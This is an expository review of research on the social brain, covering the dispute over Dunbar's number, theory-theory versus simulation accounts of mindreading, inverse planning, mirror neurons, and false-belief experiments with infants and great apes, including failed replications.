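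Dunbar's figure of 150 for human group size has less support than the general social brain hypothesis. Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind (2021) recalculated it in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, using methods that account for relatedness between species. One set of analyses gave average human group sizes of 69 to 109, with 95% intervals that together ran from 4 to 520. Another gave 16 to 42, with intervals from 2 to 336. They concluded that nobody can derive a limit on human group size in this way.

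Dunbar has objected to fitting a single line to all primates. He argues that apes need more neocortex than monkeys to manage a group of the same size, so a prediction for humans should be based on apes. He may be right, but there are very few ape species, and orangutans, which have large brains, spend much of their time alone. A line fitted to so few points can hardly give a more precise answer. Dunbar has also argued that direct counts of villages and personal networks would support 150 even without the regression. Those counts suggest that many people have somewhere between 100 and 300 relationships of some substance. They don't show that the neocortex sets the limit, because the time it takes to keep up friendships could also limit their number.

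### From group size to the mentalizing network

Even a sound correlation between neocortex size and group size would not show that the regions seen in brain scans evolved to represent other people's thoughts. The neocortex includes large areas for vision and movement, and an animal might cope with a large group by remembering who is related to whom and who won the last fight. Researchers also disagree about whether any other primate represents beliefs.

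Joanne Powell, Dunbar and colleagues looked for a more direct link by scanning 40 people for *Orbital prefrontal cortex volume predicts social network size* (2012). People with more tissue in the lower part of the frontal lobe did better on stories about who thinks what about whom, and those who did better had more social contacts. Forty people is a small sample for correlating brain structure with behaviour, and the causation could run in any direction.

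Jérôme Sallet and colleagues were better able to infer causation in *Social network size affects neural circuits in macaques* (2011), because the 23 monkeys they scanned had not chosen their companions. Keepers had housed them alone or in groups of up to seven. Monkeys from larger groups had more grey matter in parts of the superior temporal sulcus and the prefrontal cortex. This suggests that living with others enlarges these regions within one lifetime, so a person's busy social life could be both a cause and a result of a larger "social brain".

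## Do people read minds by theory or by simulation, and do mirror neurons settle it?

Brain scans show that the TPJ is active when people think about Emily's mistaken belief about John's car, but they don't show how people work out what she believes. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed two main answers. According to theory-theory, people have a rough theory of how minds work and apply it to Emily, as they apply a rough theory of physics to a cup near the edge of a table. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as a model, by imagining that they had heard only what Emily heard and noticing what they would then think.

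The answer bears on whether understanding people and caring about them are separate abilities. Someone with a good theory could work out that a colleague is grieving without feeling any grief. Someone who simulates the colleague may have to feel a faint version of the grief in order to understand it, though they still might not want to help.

### Everyday psychology as a theory

Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued for theory-theory in *Why the child's theory of mind really is a theory* (1992). A scientific theory explains what people can observe by appealing to things they can't, and everyday psychology does the same. Nobody can see Sally's belief or desire, but together they explain why she walks to the basket. If she believed the marble was there but didn't want it, she might go somewhere else.

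Gopnik and Wellman also argued that children revise this theory much as scientists revise theirs. Two-year-olds explain actions mostly by what people want. Three-year-olds begin to mention beliefs but seldom use them to predict what someone will do. By about five, most children understand that people act on their beliefs even when the beliefs are wrong.

In earlier work with Janet Astington, Gopnik found that young children also make mistakes about their own minds. Children opened a sweet box and found pencils inside. When the experimenter asked what they had thought was in the box before they opened it, many three-year-olds said pencils. They tended to make the same mistake about another child who hadn't looked inside. If children understood others by starting from a reliable view of their own minds, the question about themselves should have been easier. A simulation theorist can reply that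 the question is about a past state of mind, which children also have to reconstruct in imagination.

### Using one's own mind as a model

The idea of simulation is older than its use in psychology. Martin Davies, in *The Mental Simulation Debate* (1994), finds it in mid-century disputes about whether historians and social scientists should use the methods of physical science. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, working separately, revived it in 1986 to explain how people predict one another in daily life. On this account, people can predict others' decisions by using the same mental process that turns their own beliefs and desires into decisions. For example, a chess player can imagine sitting on the other side of the board and decide what to play from there, without making the move. This lets her predict her opponent's move without a theory of how chess players decide.

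Alvin Goldman, another early defender of simulation, used an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two men reach an airport half an hour late for different flights. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his left five minutes ago. When Kahneman and Tversky asked which man was more upset, 96% of people chose the one who had just missed his flight. Goldman doubted that so many people had a theory covering such cases, and thought it more likely that they imagined being each man. But people could also reach the same answer with a simple rule that near misses are annoying.

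Goldman, Gordon and Heal disagree about what simulation involves. Goldman thinks that people look inward to see what state the simulation has produced, then attribute that state to the other person. Gordon thinks they don't need to look inward, because someone who imagines being the other person can simply say what is true from that person's position. Heal makes the narrowest claim, which is that people predict what someone will conclude from certain facts by thinking about those facts, since nobody could store a theory of how others reason about every subject. She accepts that predicting the effects of a drug or a sleepless night requires a theory.

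### What people get wrong

Both theories can explain correct predictions, so researchers have looked at mistakes. For her 1990 doctoral thesis, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs and estimate how many a listener would recognise. They expected about half, but listeners recognised 3 of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and apparently failed to leave it out when they imagined listening. We would expect this kind of error from a simulation with the wrong input.

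The same bias is weaker in simple belief stories. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom reported in 2007 that adults who knew where someone had moved a violin were less confident that its owner would look where she had left it. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment with larger samples in 2014 and found a smaller effect. Theory-theorists can also explain the bias, because assuming that others know what we know is a rule that takes little effort and is often right.

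Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, uses the mistakes people make in predicting others to argue for theory-theory. If people predict others by running their own minds, any quirk in their own thinking should turn up in the prediction. If they instead use a theory of how minds work, they should make mistakes wherever the theory is wrong, even about people who think just as they do. Saxe argues that adults and children make this second kind of mistake.

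Adults can be too cynical when predicting others. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked married people how much responsibility they bore for good and bad things in the marriage, and how much their spouses would claim. People expected their spouses to take extra credit and dodge blame, but spouses tended to claim more than their share of both. If people had simulated their spouses, they should have predicted that they would over-claim blame too, but they seem to have relied on a theory that others are self-serving.

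Adults can also overestimate other people's rationality. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right, which people who only hear about the set-up don't expect. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols used such cases to argue that prediction is "cognitively penetrable", meaning that it depends on what the predictor believes about psychology. Simulation shouldn't be penetrable in this way, because the predictor uses their own mind rather than their beliefs about minds. Stich and Nichols return to this argument in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*.

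Simulation theorists usually answer that the input was wrong. People who only hear about the stockings don't encounter whatever produces the preference in real shoppers, so their simulation leaves it out. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* extends this defence to adults who judge others too cynically or too generously, and to children's errors in false-belief tasks. The defence is plausible for the stockings, but if simulation theorists can choose the faulty input after seeing the error, no error counts against their theory. They need to say beforehand which inputs people will get wrong.

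The stockings problem doesn't apply to Heal's version of simulation theory, because she never claimed that people simulate influences that have nothing to do with reasons. People's cynicism about their spouses is a harder objection to dismiss.

### Mixed accounts

Many researchers now think that people do both. Goldman himself came to accept a hybrid in which people rely heavily on simulation but need some theory to choose its inputs. To simulate Emily, someone must first know that hearing a plausible claim from a friend tends to produce belief. Nichols and Stich, who started from the theory side, also reached a hybrid. In their account, people use their own reasoning to predict another person's inferences but rely on stored information to work out what that person wants.

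A hybrid account needs to specify when people simulate and when they use theory, because otherwise it could fit any result and would predict nothing. For example, Daniel can predict a colleague's answer to a sum by doing the sum himself. To predict how she will drive after a night without sleep, he can't rely on simulation with his own rested mind and needs to know something about the effects of sleep loss.

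The two theories are also harder to separate than they look. On one philosophical criterion, people tacitly know a theory if the causal structure of their thinking matches the structure of the theory. A person who uses her own decision-making process to predict someone else's decision would then be using a tacit theory of decisions, the one her own process embodies. Stich and Nichols add that so many different processes are called simulation that asking which side wins isn't useful.

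### Inverse planning

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum gave the problem a mathematical form in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) and later work. Planning starts with a goal and some beliefs and produces an action. An observer sees the action and has to work backwards. Bayes' rule, which also showed the weakness of reverse inference, tells the observer how:

P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief).

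The last term is how likely the observer thought each combination of goal and belief was before seeing anything. The middle term is how likely someone with that goal and belief is to act that way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for each combination and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose Daniel gets up from his desk and is equally likely to want coffee or a document from the printer. He knows the office, so we can leave his beliefs out. His first step is towards the kitchen. The probability of that step is 0.9 if he wants coffee and 0.3 if he wants the document, since a roundabout route to the printer also starts that way. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.45 for coffee and 0.15 for the document, so the probability that he wants coffee is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. If he takes a second step with the same probabilities,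 the observer starts from 0.75 and 0.25. The products are now 0.675 and 0.075, and the probability of coffee rises to 0.675 / 0.75 = 0.9. Each step multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by three.

The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 come from a model of planning. Baker and colleagues assume that people usually choose the action that best serves their goal. In a common formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βV), where V is how good the action is given the person's goal and beliefs. When β is zero, the person acts at random, and when β is large, they almost always take the best option.

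Beliefs matter more in an experiment that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum reported in 2011. A hungry student comes out of his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look round the corner of a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people infer, as the model does, that he wanted Mexican food and thought a Mexican truck might be round the corner. Across many such scenes, the model's estimates correlated at .90 with people's average ratings of what the student wanted and at .76 with their ratings of what he believed. The fit shows that people combine the evidence in roughly the way the model does, though they may use shortcuts instead of calculating probabilities.

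The model is compatible with both theories because its equation doesn't specify where the planner comes from. A theory-theorist can point to its general principle that agents pursue their goals efficiently given what they believe. But an observer could also get P(action | goal, belief) by pretending to have Daniel's goal and seeing what she would plan to do, which is how a simulation theorist can interpret the model.

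People who predict others simply by simulating them should carry their own biases into the prediction. People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, but Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found in 1994 that people predicting someone else's project did not share this optimism. This is some evidence for theory, although people may be optimistic about their own work because they want it finished, and an observer may not share that wish.

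### Mirror neurons in the macaque

In the 1990s, recordings from single cells seemed to offer evidence in the debate. Giacomo Rizzolatti, Vittorio Gallese and their colleagues in Parma were studying macaque area F5, part of the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. In 1992 they reported that some cells fired both when a monkey grasped a piece of food and when it watched an experimenter do so. They later named these cells mirror neurons.

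*Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* (Hickok, 2009) reports that the most detailed early study classed 17% of the cells it sampled in F5 as mirror neurons. About half of these responded to only one type of action, most often grasping. The mirror neurons didn't respond to the sight of food alone or to a hand miming a grasp. Recordings from the monkeys' hand muscles showed no activity while the monkeys watched, so they were not copying the movement.

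Mirror neurons differ in how closely the seen act must match the performed one. A strictly congruent neuron responds to the same act in both cases, such as picking something up between thumb and forefinger. A broadly congruent one might fire when the monkey uses that grip and when it sees someone grasp with the whole hand. In *Mirror neurons 30 years later*, a review from Parma, Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues (2022) put the strictly congruent share at about 30%.

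The evidence in humans was mostly indirect until 2010, when Roy Mukamel and colleagues published single-neuron recordings from epilepsy patients. Some neurons responded when patients grasped something or made an emotional expression, and also when they watched someone else do the same, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Doctors had placed the electrodes to find the source of seizures, so the recordings came from areas other than the human counterpart of F5.

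Rizzolatti's group proposed that people understand an action because seeing it activates their own motor representation of it. In 1998 Gallese and Goldman suggested that mirror neurons might be part of the ability to simulate other minds, or an evolutionary forerunner of it. Others went much further. One widely repeated prediction was that mirror neurons would do for psychology what DNA had done for biology. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, counted 307 articles on mirror neurons in 2013, the peak year.

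### Why mirroring does not decide the older debate

Even if mirror neurons did everything Rizzolatti's group claimed, they would explain only part of mindreading. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, describes a man who stops at the gym on Monday morning, finds it closed, remembers that it is a public holiday and goes on to work. Nobody watching could have seen that he had forgotten the holiday, and even he felt nothing while he was forgetting it. An observer's brain therefore has no movement or feeling to copy, yet readers understand the story easily.

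Gallagher, in *Simulation trouble*, objects to calling mirror activity simulation. In simulation theory, a person uses her own mind as a model and pretends to be in another's situation. A neuron that fires at the sight of a grasp does neither. Goldman could reply that resemblance between two brain states is enough for simulation. But on that definition, the existence of mirror neurons would show that simulation occurs without showing that people use it to work out what others think.

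### Recognising actions without being able to perform them

The narrower claim, that mirror neurons explain how we understand actions, is easier to test. Rizzolatti's group supported it with three main experiments. More than half of the mirror neurons tested kept firing when the experimenter's hand disappeared behind a screen and the monkey knew an object was there. About 15% responded to the sound of an action, such as a peanut shell cracking. Some cells in the parietal lobe fired differently for grasping food to eat it than for grasping food to put it in a container, even when the container was beside the mouth.

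Hickok points out that none of these experiments measured whether the monkey understood anything, and he offers a more mundane explanation for each. A monkey that has often cracked peanuts may associate the sound with the movement, and one that expects to eat may prepare to open its mouth. F5 also contains cells that respond when the monkey sees an object it can grasp, but most researchers don't conclude that those cells recognise objects.

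Patients provide a stronger test. If people recognise actions by using their own motor representations, those who lose the ability to perform an action should no longer recognise it. Hickok reviews studies of apraxia, difficulty carrying out learned actions that often follows damage to the left side of the brain. In one, 7 of 21 patients with apraxia had no trouble judging whether someone else performed an action correctly. In another, with 37 patients, the ability to use objects correlated at .58 with the ability to recognise mimed actions, but some patients could use objects without recognising the mimes, and others showed the reverse pattern. People with damage to speech-production areas also often understand single words well. Leborne, whom Paul Broca described in 1861, could say little except "tan" but understood nearly everything people said to him.

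These cases are good evidence that people can recognise an action without being able to perform it, but they don't show that the motor system contributes nothing. Fourteen of the 21 patients with apraxia had a severe recognition problem, and the correlation of .58 is sizeable. Hickok suggests that the tests shared demands such as working memory, and damage often affects neighbouring regions too. Either could produce the correlation, but so could a motor system that helps recognition without being essential to it.

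### Training the mirror to reverse

Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Cecilia Heyes tested whether training could change mirror responses in healthy people. When someone watches an index finger move, a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex produces a larger twitch in the watcher's index finger than in the little finger. The team had people practise moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and their index finger whenever they saw a little finger move. After this training, watching an index finger move increased the response in the little finger.

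Heyes's explanation is associative learning. Babies watch their own hands move, and adults often imitate babies, so babies regularly see a movement while making it. The brain links the two as it might link a bell with food. *Learning to understand others' actions* (Press, Heyes and Kilner, 2010) also describes an experiment in which people lifted a hand when they saw a foot lift and a foot when they saw a hand lift. Premotor and parietal areas that responded more to hands after ordinary training responded more to feet after this mismatched training.

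Hickok took the finger experiment as evidence against the theory of action understanding, because people with reversed responses presumably still knew which finger they were watching. But Press and colleagues pointed out that nobody had tested whether the training affected people's understanding. They also rejected the assumption that a learned response can't be useful. Reading, for example, is learned, but it still helps people understand.

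### What "understanding" came to mean

Part of the difficulty is that the claim about mirror neurons kept changing. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* (Steinhorst and Funke, 2014) traces three versions. In the early one, observers understood an action by matching it to the same action of their own. But monkeys, which can't throw, still respond sensibly to someone who is about to. In the next version, observers matched the goal rather than the movement. Some evidence supported this version, since when monkeys learned to use reversed pliers, which grip when the hand opens, F5 cells followed the gripping rather than the hand movement. But people can tell that a dog is barking, even though the sight of a barking dog produced no activity in mirror areas in one imaging study.

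Rizzolatti and Corrado Sinigaglia answered such objections in a 2010 review. They accepted that people can recognise barking or saxophone playing without any matching motor skill. They called this visual labelling, and reserved the phrase "understanding from the inside" for people who can perform the action themselves. Steinhorst and Funke object that this makes the theory true by definition, since the only understanding that counts as real is the kind that comes with mirror activity.

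The criticism of the phrase "understanding from the inside" is fair, but the idea can be tested. In 2008, Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues reported that professional basketball players predicted the outcome of a free throw from the early part of a film better than coaches and sports journalists, who had watched a great deal of basketball but played less. If "understanding from the inside" means predicting the details of a movement better, this is evidence for it, but knowing a player's motives is a separate question.

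### Using movement to test guesses about intentions

Press and colleagues take a middle view, in which mirror neurons contribute to understanding an action but aren't the source of that understanding. A person in the street who raises a hand may be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp. Mirror neurons can't distinguish these intentions from the movement alone, but the observer also sees whether there is a taxi or a wasp. She uses this context to guess the intention, then predicts the immediate goal and how the arm should move to achieve it. Her motor system helps with the last step because it holds information about how arms usually move for a given purpose. If the movement she sees differs from her prediction, the prediction error leads her to revise her guess.

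This account has the same form as inverse planning, with context supplying the initial probabilities. It also implies that mirror neurons are learned, useful and replaceable, and it predicts that disturbing mirror areas should impair people's grasp of intentions as well as their perception of movements.

John Michael and colleagues (2014) used magnetic stimulation to disturb the hand or mouth area of people's premotor cortex, then showed them films of mimed actions. In the easiest task, people picked out a still picture from the film. In a harder one they picked the object that went with the action, and in the hardest they also had to take the context into account. Stimulating either area impaired performance with actions of that body part. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, replied that the effect was no larger in the harder tasks.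 Since all three tasks required people to perceive the action, impaired perception could explain every result.

A later study, *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions* (2022), separated the two more directly by asking people to identify either a hand action or the intention behind it. Stimulating a frontal mirror area impaired their judgement of intentions only to the extent that it impaired their identification of actions. In the scanner, judging intentions produced no additional activity in mirror areas, but it did activate regions that also responded to mentalizing tasks.

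### The verdict of 2022 and the case against it

Heyes and Catmur (2022) reviewed a decade of such work in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* and concluded that mirror areas help people distinguish between observed movements, such as types of grip, but not infer intentions. In one of their examples, quoted in the talk *Motor Mindreading?*, these areas represent the action of opening a particular bottle but not the general goal "to open". Heyes and Catmur also found strong evidence that the areas help people copy movements, and compelling evidence that the motor system helps people tell speech sounds apart in noise.

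Heyes has a stake in this verdict because the learning account is hers, but the Parma group agrees with much of it. Bonini and colleagues describe a basic agreement that mirror areas take part in perceiving actions, discriminating speech and imitating. They dispute that learning explains the origin of mirror neurons, and suggest that genes guide the neurons' development. They admit that direct evidence may never settle the question, since experience could begin to shape the brain before birth.

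At least one result on intentions points the other way. People grasp a bottle slightly differently when they mean to pour from it than when they mean to drink. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites work by Jean-François Patri and colleagues (2020) in which disturbing the inferior parietal lobule, one of the mirror areas, made people worse at telling an intention from a movement. So movement can carry some information about what a person is about to do, and mirror areas may help to extract it, but that is much simpler than working out that someone has forgotten a public holiday.

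### Later recordings

Newer recordings complicate the original account of mirror neurons. Bonini and colleagues say that studies recording from many neurons at once would have found far fewer mirror neurons if they had kept the strict criteria of the 1990s. The match between seeing and doing appears mostly in the combined activity of many cells. Some neurons respond to another individual's actions but not to the animal's own, and researchers have since found cells that respond to others' choices and rewards. A cell that fires only for someone else can help an animal keep track of who is doing what, but it is a poor candidate for simulation, which uses one's own actions as a model. Motor cortex activity during observation can also resemble that of an animal holding back a movement.

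Researchers have also looked beyond monkeys and the motor cortex, and some have found neurons in rats that respond to another animal's pain. In *Hypothalamic neurons that mirror aggression*, Yang, Bayless and colleagues (2023) studied cells in the mouse hypothalamus, a small, evolutionarily old region deep in the brain. These cells were active both when a male mouse fought and when it watched others fight. Stanford Medicine (2023), where the team works, called them the first mirror neurons found in mice.

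The team also genetically tagged the cells that were active while a mouse watched a fight and then controlled them, which nobody had done with mirror neurons in F5. Silencing the cells reduced fighting, and activating them made mice behave aggressively even towards their own reflection. The cells therefore help to cause the behaviour they mirror, but this doesn't show that a mouse uses them to understand a fight. Watching a fight may just prepare the mouse to fight. An outside researcher whom Careaga quotes in *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight* noted that most evidence links this part of the hypothalamus to producing behaviour and not necessarily to anything cognitive.

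The researchers did not investigate how watching affected the mice. According to Medical Xpress (2023), they speculate that the mice may learn to fight better, like boxers studying films of an opponent. If they are right, a mouse can mirror another's actions and use this only to compete.

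## Do infants and great apes understand false beliefs?

Gopnik and Wellman based their account of the child's theory of mind largely on what children say. In *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development* (2001), Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson pooled 178 studies of spoken false-belief tasks like the Sally-Anne story. More than 80% of children answered incorrectly at two and a half, about half answered correctly at three years and eight months, and most did soon after four.

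Children who answer a false-belief question wrongly may still know something about beliefs. Wendy Clements and Josef Perner found in 1994 that many three-year-olds looked towards the place where a mouse mistakenly thought his cheese was, while telling the experimenter that the mouse would go to where the cheese really was. Researchers then designed tests that require no speech and tried them on infants and later on apes. If a 15-month-old or a bonobo can represent a false belief, the ability doesn't depend on language.

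### Looking longer at a surprise

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon published the best-known infant study in 2005. They tested 56 infants aged 15 months, according to the University of Illinois. Each infant watched an actor hide a toy watermelon slice in a green box and, on later trials, reach into it. The toy then moved to a yellow box, either while the actor watched or while she was away. Finally, she reached into one of the boxes.

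The researchers timed how long infants looked, assuming that they look longer at events they don't expect. The University of Illinois' *Bright Babies* (2005) describes how infants looked longer at a reach into the yellow box if the actor had missed the move, even though the toy was there. If she had seen the move, they looked longer at a reach into the green box. They seemed to expect her to act on her belief, true or false. But two further versions of the story brought the design to eight combinations of belief and outcome, with only about seven infants in each.

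In *Developmental parallels in understanding minds and bodies*, Leslie (2005) wrote that the finding, if correct, strongly supported the idea that concepts such as belief appear in infancy. Perner and Ted Ruffman proposed two simpler explanations. Infants might have linked the actor, the toy and the green box after seeing them together, and looked longer at any new combination. Or they might have learned a behaviour rule, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. An infant could use this rule without understanding that people have beliefs.

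*Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* offers an explanation that doesn't require infants to predict what the actor will do. Infants may take more interest in events that someone else is watching, and so remember them better. A move the actor missed would leave a weaker memory than one she saw, and this difference could affect how long infants look.

Perner and Ruffman also argued that researchers credit four-year-olds with understanding beliefs only because the children succeed in many different situations. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) therefore tested 18-month-olds with a mistake about what an object is. An actor repeatedly hid a key in a toy penguin that came apart, and ignored a similar penguin that didn't. While she was away, someone put the two-piece penguin together under a transparent cover and hid the solid one under an opaque cover. When the actor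 returned, she would presumably mistake the visible penguin for the solid one. Infants looked longer when she reached for the visible penguin than when she reached for the hidden one. The rule that people look for things where they last saw them doesn't easily explain this.

### Looking ahead

Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra (2007) measured where two-year-olds looked before someone acted. In their film, a woman stands behind a panel with two windows and a box below each. A puppet bear puts a ball in one box, the windows light up and a sound plays, and the woman reaches through the window above the ball. After two practice trials, the woman turns away and the bear takes the ball out of the scene. This keeps children from looking at a new hiding place just because they saw the bear put the ball there. The woman turns back, the windows light up, and the film freezes.

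Two versions of the test controlled for simple strategies. In one, the woman last saw the ball in the right-hand box. In the other, she last saw it in the left-hand box, and the bear moved it to the right-hand box before taking it away. Looking at the last place the ball had been would give the right answer only in the first version, and looking at the first place only in the second. Of the 20 toddlers analysed, 17 looked first towards the side that matched the woman's belief.

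Senju and colleagues later used a similar film to test whether infants were relying on a behaviour rule. Some 18-month-olds first played with an ordinary blindfold, and others with a trick blindfold that they could see through. Both groups then watched the same film, in which a woman wore a blindfold while a puppet took away the ball. Only infants who had tried the ordinary blindfold tended to look where she would mistakenly expect the ball. A rule about her visible behaviour can't explain this difference, since it was the same for both groups.

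### The failed replication

In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the original experiment with 160 toddlers in Copenhagen and Budapest. The team, which included Southgate and Csibra, used the original films, replacing only the sound of a telephone with a bell, and registered their analysis plan before collecting data.

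Kampis and colleagues excluded 70 toddlers for procedural errors, inattention or failing to look at either side during the test. Of the other 90, 49 (54%) looked first to the correct side on the second practice trial, when the woman had no false belief. Like the original team, they analysed only these 49, because they assumed these toddlers were predicting her actions. On the false-belief test, 22 of the 49 (45%) looked first to the correct side. The proportion didn't differ reliably from chance or between the two versions of the test.

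The practice trial explains much of the problem. If toddlers look at random when the windows light up, about half will pass by chance, so keeping only those who pass doesn't select the toddlers who predict actions. In the original study, 20 of 31 passed, which isn't far above half either. Kampis and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop citing the experiment as evidence that two-year-olds understand false beliefs. They also said their result doesn't show that toddlers lack this ability, because the film failed to get toddlers to anticipate actions even when beliefs didn't matter. The blindfold experiment used the same kind of film, so its results are now less convincing.

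Other attempts have also given poor results. In *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only 7 of 22 infants looked first to the place that matched the actor's false belief. Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy classified 65 published and unpublished studies in 2018, including many that measured anticipatory looking. Failures and partial successes outnumbered full replications for every method.

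### Helping someone who is mistaken

David Buttelmann, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello studied how toddlers helped someone instead of tracking their eye movements. In their 2009 study, a man put a toy in a box and an assistant moved it to another box, either in front of him or while he was out of the room. The man then struggled to open the now-empty first box. When he had missed the move, most 18-month-olds helped him by opening the box with the toy. When he had seen the move, they tended to help him open the empty one, presumably because they inferred that he wanted something other than the toy.

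But toddlers could do this without representing a false belief. They would only need to notice that a man who missed the move doesn't know where the toy is and might want help finding it. Several teams have also failed to replicate the result.

*Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) tested whether toddlers take beliefs into account when they judge helpers. A protagonist wanted a toy, and two agents each opened a different box. If the agents had seen the toys change places, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the wanted toy. If the agents hadn't seen the switch, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the toy had been, even though it was no longer there. Toddlers seem to have judged the agents by what they were trying to do. But they could have worked this out from where each agent last saw the toy, so the result doesn't settle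 whether toddlers represent beliefs.

### Other people's beliefs in an infant's memory

Ágnes Kovács, Ernő Téglás and Ansgar Endress (2010) proposed that people register others' beliefs even when they have no reason to. Adults and seven-month-olds watched films in which a ball rolled behind a screen and sometimes left while a cartoon Smurf was away. Adults pressed a key if they saw the ball when the screen dropped. They were faster if the Smurf believed the ball was there, even when they themselves believed it had gone. Infants looked longer at an empty space where the Smurf expected a ball.

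In *A second look at automatic theory of mind* (2015), Jonathan Phillips and colleagues repeated the adult experiment and got the same reaction times. But adults also had to press a key when the Smurf left, and the timing of this key press differed between films. When the team made the timing the same, the effect disappeared. This doesn't directly explain the infants' looking, because the infants pressed no keys.

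Southgate has since suggested that very young infants give others' attention so much weight that it can distort their own memories. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, which measured infants' pupil size, supports this. Nine-month-olds expected an object to be where an agent falsely believed it was, but 18-month-olds remembered where it really was. The younger infants' errors didn't predict whether they would correctly anticipate the agent's reach. So an agent's belief can influence what an infant remembers without the infant understanding that the agent holds it.

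### ManyBabies 2

After the failed replications, researchers on both sides of the dispute formed ManyBabies 2, a collaboration among dozens of laboratories. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the collaboration's first study. Reviewers accepted the methods before the team collected the data, a format called a registered report.

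In the film, a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of two exits and hides in the box beside that exit. The bear follows the mouse into the tunnel, and researchers measure which exit viewers look at before the bear comes out. In the test, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either watches the move or sees neither hiding place.

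The study therefore compared knowledge with ignorance and didn't test false belief. A bear that hasn't seen the mouse enter either box has no mistaken belief about where the mouse is. The team started with this comparison because most researchers think that knowledge and ignorance are easier to track than false beliefs.

Adults behaved as predicted. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, a dissertation by a member of the team, contains the full results. The estimates for the first test trial imply the following shares of looking time at the exit near the mouse, out of all the time spent looking at either exit:

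| Group | Bear knew where the mouse was | Bear didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 703 adults | 58% | 38% |
| 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months | 56% | 66% |

The toddlers looked more at the mouse's exit when the bear was ignorant, the opposite of the prediction. The data were about 21 times as likely if the two conditions differed as if they didn't, so chance is a poor explanation. However, toddlers' first looks gave only weak evidence of a difference.

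Toddlers had correctly anticipated the bear's path in the practice trials, so the film did not fail as Southgate's did. The team found it most plausible that the test required more attention than toddlers could give. Adults often looked back and forth between the bear and the mouse as the mouse moved, especially when the bear was watching. Toddlers mostly watched the mouse and may have missed what the bear could see. The team also considered that toddlers might expect the mouse to signal to the ignorant bear, but had no direct evidence for this.

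Other experiments suggest that children this young understand something about seeing. Schuwerk and Rakoczy (2021), in *Social Interaction in Infancy*, describe infants who follow an adult's head turn, but not when she is blindfolded. Toddlers also expect someone to reach for an object she can see rather than one hidden from her. The ManyBabies 2 result is therefore stronger evidence that the film is a poor test for toddlers than that toddlers don't understand what others know.

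### Films for apes

Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Tomasello reported in 2008 that chimpanzees competing for food took account of whether a rival had seen where it was hidden, but didn't distinguish a rival who was mistaken about the location from one who didn't know it.

Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues got a different result with eye tracking in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016). They showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films of a man and an attacker in an ape suit. The attacker hid in one of two haystacks, moved to the other while the man was away and then left. The man came back with a stick. In a second film, the attacker hid a stolen object instead. In both, most of the apes that looked at either hiding place looked first where the man should have expected to find his target.

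Cecilia Heyes suggested that the apes might be responding to movements and colours rather than to what anyone was thinking. Krupenye's team replaced the characters with moving shapes, and the apes no longer looked ahead in the same way. This makes her explanation less likely, but the apes could still have used the rule that people search for an object where they last saw it.

Kano and colleagues (2019) adapted the blindfold test to deal with that rule. Some apes first learned that a barrier was opaque, while others learned that a similar-looking barrier was see-through up close, though not from a distance. All the apes then watched a man stand behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque tended to look where he would mistakenly search. They must have used their own experience to judge what he could see, much as simulation theory proposes.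 But an ape could do this and then apply the rule about where he last saw the object, without representing his belief.

These studies have better controls than many infant studies, but they involve few animals, and mostly the same researchers ran them. Takuya Hayashi and colleagues (2020) found similar gaze patterns in macaques, which disappeared when they silenced neurons in the mPFC. This suggests that the macaques needed the region for the task, but not that they used it to represent beliefs.

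In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested whether bonobos respond to a partner's ignorance. A person hid a treat under one of three cups while the bonobo watched. The bonobo's partner, a man sitting opposite, either saw the hiding place or had his view blocked. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often and more quickly when he hadn't seen where the treat was. Only three bonobos took part, and this too was a test of ignorance, not false belief. The pointing also isn't evidence of concern for the man, because the bonobo got the treat if he found it.

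### Four accounts and the tests between them

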